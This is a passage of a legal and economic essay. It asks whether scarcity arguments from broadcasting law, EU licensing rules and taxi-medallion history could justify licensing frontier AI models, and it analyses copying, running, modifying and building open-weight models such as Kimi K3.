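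If Benjamin is right, a government cannot cite a shortage to justify regulation that makes the shortage worse. That argument would count particularly against a licensing scheme that capped the number of frontier AI developers. The cap would make developers scarce, and the government could not then use that scarcity to justify the cap.

Judges have also doubted the scarcity argument. Robert Bork, on the federal appeals court in Washington, observed in 1986 that newsprint and delivery trucks are scarce too, though he applied *Red Lion* because it bound him. The Supreme Court acknowledged the criticism in a footnote in 1984 and said it would wait for a signal from Congress or the FCC that technology had changed enough. The FCC gave that signal in 1987, when it dropped the fairness doctrine and announced that scarcity no longer justified giving broadcasters less protection than the press, but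 the Court did not reconsider *Red Lion* in response.

Justice Clarence Thomas criticized *Red Lion* more bluntly in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a case about swearing on live television. He joined the Court's ruling for the FCC on a point of administrative law, but wrote separately that *Red Lion* had been unconvincing when the Court decided it and had become even less convincing since. He pointed out that the text of the First Amendment does not distinguish broadcasting from print, and that the number of broadcast stations had roughly doubled since 1969.

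No majority has followed him. As of 2026, *Red Lion* is still the law for broadcasters, although the FCC repealed the reply rules in 2000. The Court has shown no wish to extend that decision. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies remove and rank posts. The majority sent both cases back to the lower courts, but it relied heavily on *Tornillo* and rejected the idea that a state may correct what it sees as an imbalance in private speech.

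### Whether scarcity was the real ground

Trouillard, a fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project when she wrote, thinks both supporters and critics of *Red Lion* have misread it. She first argues that the opinions confuse scarcity with interference. Two people who try to sit in the same place on a bench get in each other's way even if the park is full of empty benches. Similarly, stations would still need rules to keep them apart if frequencies were unlimited, but those rules would be purely technical. Interference alone therefore cannot explain why a station has to give Fred Cook airtime. She thinks scarcity cannot explain it either, for the reason Coase gave.

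Trouillard bases her explanation on the licence itself, a legal privilege that the state enforces against everybody else. She reasons that by granting licences, the state shapes the market and leaves listeners dependent on the few who hold them, so it may also require those few to serve the public. On this reading, White's most important sentence is that licence holders stand no better than the people the government turned away. The Court later described broadcasters as "public trustees", with more freedom than an arm of government and less than a newspaper. Trouillard would apply the same bargain to social media platforms, because Section 230 protects them from liability for much of what their users post.

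This explains parts of *Red Lion* that scarcity explains badly, especially White's remark that established stations owed their head start to the government even where channels were unused, but it goes too far as an account of the whole decision. White wrote that the government may restrain licence holders "[b]ecause of the scarcity of radio frequencies", and his final holding lists scarcity first, ahead of the government's role in allocating frequencies and the claims of people who could not get access to them. Trouillard also says that the end of scarcity was never a justification for dropping the fairness doctrine, which is hard to reconcile with the FCC's explanation in 1987.

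The logic is also a problem, because if a privilege from the state is enough to justify duties, the state could require newspapers to hold licences, call the licences privileges and attach whatever duties it liked. Ruling this out requires an independent reason for the state to hand out exclusive permissions in a medium at all, and for radio that reason is interference. *Tornillo* is also a difficulty for her argument. As Burger noted in passing, Congress had given failing newspapers an antitrust exemption for joint operations. Despite that valuable legal privilege, the Court struck down the Florida law.

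The two accounts are more compatible than Trouillard allows. The government may grant exclusive rights to speak on a frequency because frequencies are physically scarce, and having granted those rights, it may ask for something in return.

### Whether an AI licence could rely on Red Lion

Suppose Congress enacted Altman's licence and a developer sued, claiming a right to publish its model. The government's lawyers could cite *Red Lion*, but they would have trouble showing a physical limit, because one company's model does not garble another's answers. If they argued instead that few firms can afford the chips or hire the researchers, they would be describing the lack of know-how and equipment that White distinguished from the shortage of frequencies. They would also be repeating Tornillo's argument, applied to data centres instead of printing presses. A footnote in *Red Lion* left the question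 of economic scarcity open in 1969, but after *Tornillo* and *Turner* the argument would be very unlikely to succeed.

Even a judge who accepted the comparison might not uphold the licence. *Red Lion* allows the government to make those who hold a scarce resource share it with those who don't. A duty to let rivals or researchers use a model would at least resemble that. But a duty to test whether a model can copy itself onto outside computers would not require any sharing, and no shortage would explain it.

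Under Trouillard's theory, the government could instead attach duties to a benefit. For example, a developer that accepted free time on a public supercomputer might also have to accept safety testing. But these duties would bind only developers who took the benefit, so this approach would not support a law that forbids everyone else to build a model. Courts also limit how far the government can use benefits to control speech.

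### Whether publishing model weights is speech

The government needs none of these arguments if releasing weights isn't speech. The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States restricted the export of strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him by two votes to one. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain their ideas to each other. Requiring them to get permission before publishing it was therefore a prior restraint, the kind of restriction on speech that American courts distrust most. The full court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed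 its rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case. Officials had told him he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper but needed a licence to export the same encryption code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that code also makes machines do things, and that the government may regulate what code does if the rule passes intermediate scrutiny. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed.

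Neither case settles the legal status of model weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a co-author of *Untangling AI Openness*, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. On this view, the encryption cases protected source code because people use it to communicate, whereas a file of billions of numbers produced by a training run communicates nothing to a human reader. This argument rejects only a general right, so a government that banned a model for the political slant of its answers would still face First Amendment problems.

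The weaker reply compares weights to the grooves of a record, which are also unreadable, though the First Amendment plainly protects records. A record holds a particular performance that somebody chose to share, whereas a model holds no particular message until someone types a question. The stronger reply is that researchers learn from weights by taking them apart, altering them and publishing the altered versions for others to test, which is a good part of how the field shares its results. This reasoning would justify protecting some releases more convincingly than others. A laboratory that publishes weights with a paper on how it made them is in much the same position as Bernstein, unlike a company that ships the same file inside a product.

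The government's burden of proof would depend on whether a court treated publishing model weights as speech. If publishing them were fully protected speech, requiring a licence would be a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Where courts have allowed such requirements, as with film censorship boards in the 1960s, they have insisted on fast decisions and prompt review by a judge. If a court followed *Junger* and treated weights as partly expressive and partly functional, the requirement would face intermediate scrutiny, and the government would need evidence of a substantial danger. If weights were not speech, the government would need only a rational reason, as it does for most economic regulation.

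The wording of the licence would also matter. Altman preferred a capability threshold to a compute threshold. If a capability threshold depended on how persuasive a model's words are, it would come close to regulating speech for its content, which courts normally judge by their strictest test. A compute threshold would be easier to defend in court because it applies regardless of what a model says.

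A licence to train a model looks more like a rule about industrial equipment than a licence to release one does, and a developer would find it harder to argue that training is a form of speech. The government could still lose a challenge to a training licence, however. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press, even though the tax applied to materials rather than to speech itself.

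## How to test a claim that scarcity justifies a licence

In *Red Lion* and *Tornillo*, the Supreme Court considered whether scarcity justified a restriction on speech. Most licences do not restrict speech, so a test for them has to come from elsewhere. The European Union's general conditions for licences in many trades are a good starting point.

### What European law requires of a licence

The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as the Services Directive, limits when member states may require a business to seek permission. Under Article 9, the scheme must not discriminate against the business, it must be justified by an "overriding reason relating to the public interest", and no less restrictive measure would be enough. A less restrictive measure may fail, for example, because an inspection after the event would come too late.

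Article 10 requires officials to use clear, objective criteria published in advance and to grant permission as soon as an applicant meets them. Under Article 11, the permission normally has no end date. The usual licence in European law is therefore a qualification licence.

Article 12 applies when a state limits the number of permits "because of the scarcity of available natural resources or technical capacity". It does not mention high costs of entry. The state must choose among applicants by an impartial and well-publicised procedure. The permits must last for a limited period and cannot renew automatically, and the outgoing holder may not get any advantage in the next round.

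Article 12 governs how states allocate permits when there are not enough. It contains no words allowing states to require permits in such cases, although the court's 2016 press release, *EU law precludes concessions for the exercise of tourist and leisure-orientated business*, describes it as doing so. A state may give a shortage as its public-interest reason under Article 9, but it must still show that no less restrictive measure would work.

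The European Union's directive does not govern taxi medallions, radio frequencies or driving licences, because its preamble excludes taxis, matters covered by the separate rules on electronic communications, and ordinary traffic rules. Its conditions are still a useful checklist for all three.

### Who has to show that something is scarce

The leading cases are about Italian beaches, where businesses hold concessions to run bars and bathing areas on state-owned shore. Italy extended the existing concessions to 2012, then to 2015, 2020 and finally 2033, so newcomers had little chance to compete for them.

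The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (cinquième chambre)* (2016), better known as *Promoimpresa*, arose from two disputes over these extensions. In one, a company with a kiosk, bathing area and pontoon on Lake Garda wanted to keep a concession that was due to end in 2010. The court held that if the shore was scarce in the sense of Article 12, an extension by law amounted to automatic renewal, which the directive forbids. It left the Italian courts to decide whether the shore was scarce, but said they must consider that municipalities granted the concessions.

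Ginosa, a municipality in Puglia, nevertheless told its beach businesses in December 2020 that their concessions would run until the end of 2033. Italy's competition authority sued. The municipality and the businesses replied that Article 12 did not apply because many other stretches of the local coast were free.

In *Autorita Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (Commune de Ginosa)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union did not say whether this was true. It held that a state may assess scarcity for the whole country, for each municipality, or by combining the two, and it considered the combination balanced. The state's criteria must always be objective, non-discriminatory, transparent and proportionate. The authority responsible for the permits assesses the facts, and a national court can review its assessment.

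Article 9 forbids a licensing scheme unless its conditions hold, so a state that cannot produce evidence for them is in a weak position, though the court did not frame this as a burden of proof. The beach businesses had an interest in denying scarcity, since admitting it would have exposed them to competition. People who want a cap on their competitors have an interest in asserting it, which is a good reason to also want evidence from people who do not stand to gain.

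Article 46 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), known as the Electronic Communications Code, governs how states authorise the use of radio spectrum. States must favour general authorisation, which lets anyone who follows published conditions transmit without an individual right to a frequency. They may grant individual rights only where these are necessary for efficient use in light of demand. They must consider factors including interference and quality of service, and aim for the "least onerous authorisation regime possible".

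A state can grant individual rights without fixing their number. Under the text of the Code on Better Regulation, states grant individual rights on request where such rights are necessary, subject to certain other rules. One of these rules, Article 55 (*Procedure for limiting the number of rights of use to be granted*), requires a state considering a limit to give its reasons clearly, with due weight to the benefits for users and to competition, and to review the limit as appropriate.

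The European Commission wants to replace the Code with a Digital Networks Act. The Act was still a proposal in June, when the Council circulated an opinion on it by the European Economic and Social Committee (2026). According to Inside Privacy's *Seven major changes in the European Commission's proposal*, states could still grant individual rights where efficient use requires them, but those rights would generally have no time limit, which is the reverse of Article 12. Aalto University's *Introduction to Digital Networks Act* (2026) notes that the proposal would also require underused spectrum to be shared. A limited term is therefore only one way to stop the holder of a scarce resource from leaving it unused.

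These rules and the history of radio suggest seven questions to ask when somebody says that scarcity justifies a licence.

### 1. What exactly is scarce, and in what unit?

"Spectrum" and "the coast" are too broad to be called scarce or plentiful. A checkable claim names a unit, a place and a time, such as FM channels in New York today or metres of beach in Ginosa this summer. The evidence is then how many units exist, how many are in use and how many more units people want.

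Italy ordered something like this in 2018, when a new law gave the authorities two years to map the coastline and identify the existing concessions. The same law extended those concessions for 15 years without waiting for the results.

Whether a resource is scarce can depend on the area chosen. Suppose a country has 1,000 km of beach and businesses occupy 300 km of it, including all 4 km in the most popular resort. A new business can't get a beach in that resort, even though the country has plenty. People go wrong when they quote whichever total suits them, or cite a high price instead of counting what is available.

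### 2. Is it rival?

One can test whether a resource is scarce by adding one more user and seeing what happens to the others. The effect often depends on how many users there already are. One more car on a motorway at three in the morning delays nobody, but at rush hour it slows everyone behind it. Good evidence therefore consists of measurements at different levels of use.

A common mistake is to treat anything that people pay for as rival. Another is to confuse a thing with whatever carries it. A lecture is not rival even though the seats in the hall are, so a recording can end the shortage without adding seats.

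### 3. Do users harm one another in ways that price and contract do not settle?

If a rich family moves to a town and bids up the price of houses, other buyers are worse off. But sellers gain what buyers lose, and no house becomes less useful. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and seldom see it as a reason for the government to step in. Smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing is different because their loss is not a payment to anybody else. People who complain that they have been outbid for something scarce are usually describing a pecuniary externality.

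The people involved can sometimes settle even a real harm by contract, as two neighbouring radio stations can. Whether this is possible depends partly on how many of them there are, whether they can tell who harmed them, and what a deal would cost. Suppose an extra car in a crowded city centre delays 20,000 travellers by one second each. The total delay is about five and a half hours, but nobody will negotiate or sue over a second.

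### 4. Is the limit natural, temporary or made by rules?

If supply would grow without the rule, the rule is at least part of the limit. If a lasting doubling of the price would lead producers to make more within a few years, the shortage is temporary. A limit that would remain after both changes is natural, or nearly so.

Barcelona's cap on private-hire licences is a clear case of a limit set by rules rather than by a physical constraint such as the width of its streets. Spain in English's *EU's Court of Justice rejects Barcelona's ride-hailing restrictions* (2023) reports that, after protests by taxi drivers, the city granted only one private-hire licence for every 30 taxi licences. The court found that this violated the freedom of companies such as Uber to set up in the city.

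Many limits, including those on radio, are partly natural and partly the result of regulation. Mediaset's network operator wanted to use its Italian television frequencies for 5G, and the regulator refused. MLex's *Preventing 5G reuse of radio-frequency license is allowed, EU top court rules* (2026) reports that EU law allows such refusals. The regulator may have had good reasons, but its decision leaves less spectrum for mobile phones than is physically available.

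A licensing law passed because of a temporary shortage may outlast it. A factory that takes three years to build cannot relieve a shortage now, but the law may still be in force thirty years later. Article 55 of the Code provides for regular review, which helps only if officials are willing to lift the limit.

### 5. Does the licence attach to the scarce thing itself?

The test is to compare what the licence forbids with what is in short supply. A dry region might sensibly license wells and limit how many litres each owner may pump. Licensing bakeries because bakers use water would make much less sense, since a laundry could go on using far more water without a licence, while a baker who relied on rainwater would need one.

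People who make this mistake usually reason that an activity needs a licence because it needs a scarce input. This could be right if the activity accounted for nearly all use of the input, or if officials could not monitor the input directly, but somebody has to show that one of these conditions holds.

The conditions of the licence need the same check. A water shortage justifies a limit on pumping and a fair way of choosing who may pump, but not a test of the well-owner's character.

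### 6. Can it be enforced?

An authority has to be able to find and stop people who act without a licence. Evidence can come from how many people take part in similar activities, how visible they are and how often inspectors catch offenders. A powerful radio transmitter is hard to hide because inspectors can trace its signal.

The harm that unlicensed users do matters as much as their number. If licensed boats take 95 per cent of the fish, a few anglers without permits make little difference to the stock, but one unlicensed transmitter on a frequency that pilots use could cause a disaster.

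A licence can be justified even if some people will evade it, but ease of enforcement is not a reason to introduce one.

### 7. Would a milder tool do?

A test of a licence should compare it with the best alternative, such as a charge for use, a published rule with inspections, a duty to notify the authorities, or tradable rights. Defenders of a licence often compare it with doing nothing, which makes it look better than it is. The best evidence comes from cases where somebody tried one of the alternatives.

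The case for a licence depends largely on whether anyone can repair the damage afterwards. A fine after an inspection may be enough for a restaurant with dirty tables, but it is a poor way to prevent an explosion at a chemical plant. Tools milder than a licence are not always weaker, since a general rule such as Wheeler's standards of behaviour binds everyone.

### Three licences compared

If a thing is non-rival, scarcity cannot justify licensing it, however expensive it is. If a rule created the scarcity, anyone who defends the licence must also defend the rule. The table applies the questions to an FM frequency, a New York taxi medallion and a driving licence.

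| Question | FM frequency in a large city | New York taxi medallion | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce? | Channels, about 25 per city | Permits, about 13,500 in 2014 | No shortage of permits |
| Is it rival? | Yes | Yes, one cab to a medallion | No |
| Do users harm one another? | Yes, by interference | Yes, by crowding the streets | Yes, in crashes |
| What sets the limit? | Mostly nature, partly rules | Rules | There is no limit |
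| Does the licence attach to the scarce thing? | Yes | Not to street space | Nothing scarce to attach to |
| Can it be enforced? | Mostly | Yes for street hails | Mostly |
| Would a milder tool do? | For weak devices only | Probably | Not for testing skill |

The answers for the FM frequency support a limited number of exclusive rights and a fair way of choosing who gets them, such as an auction.

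The New York taxi medallion, a licence to operate a cab, is a more instructive example. During the Depression, so many unemployed New Yorkers took up cab driving that fares fell and drivers struggled to earn a living. In 1937 the city stopped issuing new medallions. The number later settled at 11,787 and stayed there until 1996. By 2014, sales of new medallions had raised it to about 13,500.

New York had plenty of cars and willing drivers, so the buyer of a taxi medallion was paying for permission to operate a cab. If an owner could lease a medallion to drivers for $50,000 a year after expenses, a buyer content with a 5 per cent return would pay $1 million for it. If the city allowed enough new cabs to cut that income to $10,000, the same buyer would pay only $200,000.

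Actual prices peaked at more than $1 million around 2014, partly because of reckless lending. By then Uber and similar companies had begun to bring in the competition that the cap had kept out. Their cars could not pick up passengers who hailed them on the street, but people with an app no longer needed to hail a cab, and the city did not cap the permits these cars used. By 2018 there were tens of thousands of them, and medallions were selling for less than $200,000, far less than many drivers had borrowed to buy one.

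The best defence of the cap is that street space is rival. New York stopped issuing most new permits for app-based cars in 2018, partly because of congestion. But the medallion system was a poor way to ration streets. It limited taxis but not private cars or delivery vans, and the cap matched the number of licences that already existed, with no measurement of how much traffic the streets could carry. A congestion charge puts a price on street space and can apply to every vehicle that uses it.

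The cap itself makes medallions scarce, so defending it by citing that scarcity is circular. The scarcity also made the cap very hard to remove. At $1 million each, 13,500 medallions were worth $13.5 billion, and nearly all of that value depended on the city continuing to turn applicants away. Owners who had borrowed to buy at that price had a strong reason to oppose new medallions, and officials could not issue many without ruining people who had followed the rules.

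The driving licence does not address scarcity, yet hardly anyone wants to abolish it. Americans hold more than 230 million licences, and there is no quota. Road space is scarce at rush hour, but the licence does not ration it, because licensed drivers may use the roads as much as they like.

States require a driving licence because a bad driver can kill people who never agreed to the risk. Speed limits and compulsory insurance help, but they do not show whether a new driver can stop in time. A lawsuit after a fatal crash comes too late for the victim, which is the reason Article 9 of the Services Directive gives for checking people in advance.

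## Whether open-weight models are scarce

Wheeler argued that, unlike the airwaves, AI algorithms are not scarce, because anyone can get an open model for free. Whether he was right depends on whether people want to copy the model, run it, modify it or build an equally capable one, since a shortage that prevents one of these may not affect the others.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and on 27 July it published the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and says that no open model had reached that size before.

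### Copying

According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the model's weights are in a 4-bit format. At eight bits to a byte, its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can download that in a little over three hours.

The real file is somewhat larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It averages about 4.5 bits per parameter because some of the numbers need more precision than 4 bits allow. The extra size adds about 20 minutes to the download, but the file still fits on an ordinary 2-terabyte drive.

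The table compares K3 with a much smaller model. Accelerators are the specialised chips, mostly GPUs, that run large models.

| | Kimi K3 | A model of 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Size at 4 bits per parameter | 1.4 terabytes | 13.5 gigabytes |
| Download at 1 gigabit a second | 3 hours 7 minutes | 1 minute 48 seconds |
| Memory needed just to hold it | Ten accelerators with 141 gigabytes each | A good laptop |

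Downloading an open-weight model does not affect anyone else's copy. The millionth copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* works as well as the first, whereas a city has room for about 25 FM stations, and one more would interfere with somebody's reception. People can also get K3 without going to Moonshot, because another account has posted a copy on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models, in 96 parts of about 17 gigabytes each.

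Hugging Face shows a download count for each model. The count for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters from January 2026, was 5.35 million. Counts for the company's older models, listed on the page Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), ranged from 4,700 to 220,000. The count normally covers the past month and measures requests for files, many of them from automated systems that fetch the same model repeatedly. Most of the 5.35 million requests were almost certainly not for complete copies, because that many copies at 4 bits per parameter would total nearly 3 million terabytes. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many people use the model, but it does show that Hugging Face had no need to ration copies.

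The remaining limits are legal. Moonshot AI's copyright licence lets people copy, change and sell K3 without paying a fee. But a business that sells access to models, and whose corporate group takes in more than $20 million in any 12 months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

Many developers of open-weight models place few limits on their use. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 61 per cent had standard permissive licences, which allow almost any use, and about 21 per cent came with a policy against certain uses. They also doubt that copyright covers weights at all, because it protects human authorship. If a developer's terms do exclude somebody, the developer created that limit,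 and lifting it would leave other users no worse off.

### Running

To answer a question, a computer has to keep the weights in fast memory and do arithmetic with them. Ten of Nvidia's H200 accelerators together have 1,410 gigabytes of memory, which is just enough to hold 1.4 terabytes of weights and leaves almost none for the rest of the computation. K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters, less than 4 per cent, for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. This saves a great deal of arithmetic but little memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

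A user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that they had run K3 on 16 H200s. The weights took up about 103 gigabytes of memory on each chip. The remaining memory had room for about 309,000 tokens of text, shared among all users. K3 can in principle handle a million tokens at once, so a document near that limit would not have fit on this system, even with only one user.

The user then measured how the system performed as more requests arrived. With one request at a time, it produced 16.8 tokens a second and typically took 28 seconds to finish an answer. With 54 requests at once, it produced about 147 tokens a second in total, but the typical wait rose to a minute and the longest was 102 seconds. Total output was still rising at that point, so the machines had not reached their limit. Running a model is still rival, because each user waited longer when others were using the system.

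More machines can relieve the congestion, even if the developer doesn't own them. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, whose weights it had not yet published, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that publishing the weights would open up capacity that other companies had already built. Copying the model is non-rival, so Moonshot could ease the shortage of capacity to run it by letting others copy it.

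Still, a free file is of limited use to someone who cannot run it. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, call frontier models "impure public goods" for this reason. They compare these models to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so large that readers must hire a guide to find anything. The comparison fits K3 well but a 27-billion-parameter model poorly, since a person with a good laptop can run one at home without slowing anyone else down.

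Users of K3 compete for time on chips with everybody else who wants the same chips, including people who run closed models or forecast the weather. A licence for K3 would not restrict those other users, so by the fifth question of the test, a licence meant to deal with the shortage should apply to the chips.

### Modifying

People usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples of what they want. Fine-tuning every parameter takes several times as much memory as running the model. A popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them.

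Suppose one layer of a model is a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers, or 25 million. The correction is the product of two thin grids, one of 5,000 by 16 and the other of 16 by 5,000. Together they hold 160,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the original, and only these have to change during training. The whole model must still be held in memory, so fine-tuning K3 takes a cluster of accelerators, but a single high-end graphics card is enough for a model of 27 billion parameters.

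In his essay for Brookings, Wheeler quotes a leaked Google memo. According to the memo, the barrier to "training and experimentation" had fallen from the total output of a major research organisation to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". That is believable for fine-tuning a small model that a well-funded laboratory has already trained, but far from true for training a frontier model from scratch. Wheeler does not separate the two, which makes his argument seem stronger than it is.

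Modifying a model does not use it up. If a hospital adapts a model to read medical notes, the original is still available for someone else to adapt for chess. As with running a model, any competition is for the computers needed to do it.

### Making a new model of equal strength

Matching K3 without starting from its weights takes a large amount of computing power, suitable data and people who know how to use both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, K3's smaller predecessor. The 16 H200 chips in the user's report were running K3 and answering questions after 13 minutes, but training K2.5 on them would have taken almost 29 years if each chip managed 400 trillion operations a second in practice.

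The computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls quickly, though. Epoch tentatively estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Less than six months later, Moonshot released K2.5, which scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's capability index and was trained with about an eleventh of the computing. The comparison is rough, because the GPT-5 figure is speculative and such estimates leave out failed experiments. Later developers can also learn from what earlier ones published.

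One laboratory's success does not prevent another from building an equally good model. If anything is scarce in building models, it is the chips, data and people that laboratories need, and the test has to be applied to each of these separately.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Open models are months behind closed ones, though the exact gap depends on how one measures it. Because the gap is this small, it matters that people can copy open models freely.

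In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that since January the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on Epoch's index, which combines many standard tests into a single score. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier estimated the gap at three months and seven points. The gap on particular skills can differ from the average. In Epoch's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

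A small error in a score can move the lag by months. Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first closed model in Epoch's table to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months. If K2.6's true score were two points lower, which is within Epoch's margin of error (148.4 to 159.3), its nearest closed equivalent would be GPT-5 and the lag would be more than eight months. The errors for different models may partly cancel out, but a lag of "four months" is still best read as anywhere from about three months to most of a year.

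The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests to measure the lag in one field, hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. The first set of tests consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

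AISI also gave the models a simulated company network of about 20 machines to break into. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model that had not been at the frontier seven months earlier. Overall, AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

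AISI tested only two open models this time and did not try hard to get their best performance, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared. Nobody defended the simulated network, so the results are a weak guide to attacks on a well-defended company. AISI also warns against applying its cyber results to other skills. For AI in general, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months, based on outside data.

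All these figures measure how old the closed models are that open ones have caught up with, not how far ahead the best closed model is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis and had matched a version of GPT-5 from only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. AISI makes a similar point about two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it had seen. Nobody could yet say when open models would make the same jumps.

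K3 came out after these measurements. Moonshot concedes that it trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. By Moonshot's figures, K3 was level with them on command-line tasks (88.3 per cent against 88.0 and 88.8) but well behind on physics research problems (23.4 against 28.6 and 32.3). Moonshot ran many of the tests itself, and developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, so independent results may be less favourable.

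### Why copies fall outside any scarcity argument

Wheeler's claim holds up well for copying. The weights are non-rival, because one person's use of them leaves no less for others, however many copies exist. This answers the second question of the test and means that open-weight models are not scarce.

A fraudster may use a copy of K3 to harm somebody who never agreed to it, and that may be a good reason for regulation. But a rule against interference is meant to keep legitimate users out of each other's way. The fraud isn't caused by crowding, because the victim would be no better off if the fraudster had the only copy in the world.

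If the recent pattern continues, people who cannot get the weights of today's best closed model will probably be able to download a comparably capable open-weight model within a year. Such a brief shortage is a weak basis for a permanent licensing system.

### Licences for the frontier only

Defenders of Altman's proposal can reply that it would require a licence only for models above a high threshold, so millions of copies of weaker models are irrelevant to it.

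This is the right reading of Altman, and it weakens Wheeler's use of small free models against him. But the line between the two groups moves. When Altman testified in May 2023, the frontier was GPT-4, which scores about 126 on Epoch's index. In August 2025 OpenAI itself published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores almost 141. A capability threshold set just above GPT-4 would by now cover many models that anyone can download.

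A fixed compute threshold would fail in the other direction, by missing capable models trained with less compute. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took little more than a quarter as much compute to train as GPT-4, although K2.5 scores 22 points higher. Chae and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act begins to require disclosure of safety risks from the largest models at 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch's estimate for K2.5 is below that too. Altman did say that a compute threshold would have to move, but someone would have to move it often, and in the right direction, for "frontier only" to keep its meaning.

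Even with a perfect threshold, the reply does not show that frontier models are scarce in the relevant sense. OpenAI could let a thousand universities copy GPT-5.6 Sol's weights at no cost beyond that of the downloads. It keeps the weights on private servers because it sells access and, in part, because it worries about misuse. The model is excludable but not rival, like a film on a subscription service, and a public licence would not make it easier to obtain. Frontier developers do have to compete for the means of making the next model, so the reply concerns the fourth act.

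### A few suppliers

The second reply is that existing models are abundant but future ones may not be. Tan and colleagues point out that only a few organisations can afford to train large models, and that companies such as Meta can stop releasing theirs, or attach stricter terms, whenever they like.

There are signs that companies that published model weights are withholding the weights of some newer models or tightening their licence terms. Wheeler's leading example of openness was Meta's LLaMA, but Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, the same way, although Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen model in July 2025. Moonshot has tightened its terms by introducing a separate agreement for big hosting businesses with K3. Willison recalls that its copyright licence of July 2025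 only added a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name.

New suppliers have also appeared. Scientific American reports that OpenAI and Google now publish some open-weight models but keep their best ones closed, and that the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released its first in July 2026. A company short of computing power has a commercial reason to publish its models, as Moonshot did.

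This reply is also about making new models. If every developer stopped publishing, people could still copy, run and modify K3 for as long as they had machines to run it on. But K3 would fall another month behind the best closed models every month, for as long as those models kept improving. That would hurt people who rely on open models, and Wheeler was too quick to treat a "continually growing" supply as assured.

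The small number of suppliers is a reason to want more of them, but a licence would make it more expensive to become one. Tan and colleagues propose public money and infrastructure for training and running open models. Whether the existing suppliers have too much market power is a separate question, and competition law can address it without licensing models.

### What a release leaves out

The third reply comes from critics of the word "open". Chae and colleagues observe that most open models are released as weights alone. Moonshot published more than the weights for K3. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists a technical report, fast code for parts of the model, software that helps the model's many components communicate, and tools for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), but not the training data.

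Tan and colleagues say that source code used to give people the complete blueprint, whereas weights give them only the finished product. Someone with the weights can test how a model behaves but can't reliably find out what data it learned from or check the developer's claims about its training. Some groups do publish everything that went into making a model. EleutherAI, for example, released its Pythia models with their training data so that researchers could study how the models developed.

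Nobody needs the training data to copy or run K3. Fine-tuning also works without it, although someone who knows what a model was trained on can choose better examples and is less likely to be surprised by the result. The lack of data matters most to outsiders trying to build an equal model, because they have to assemble the data again and rediscover many of the decisions that the report leaves out.

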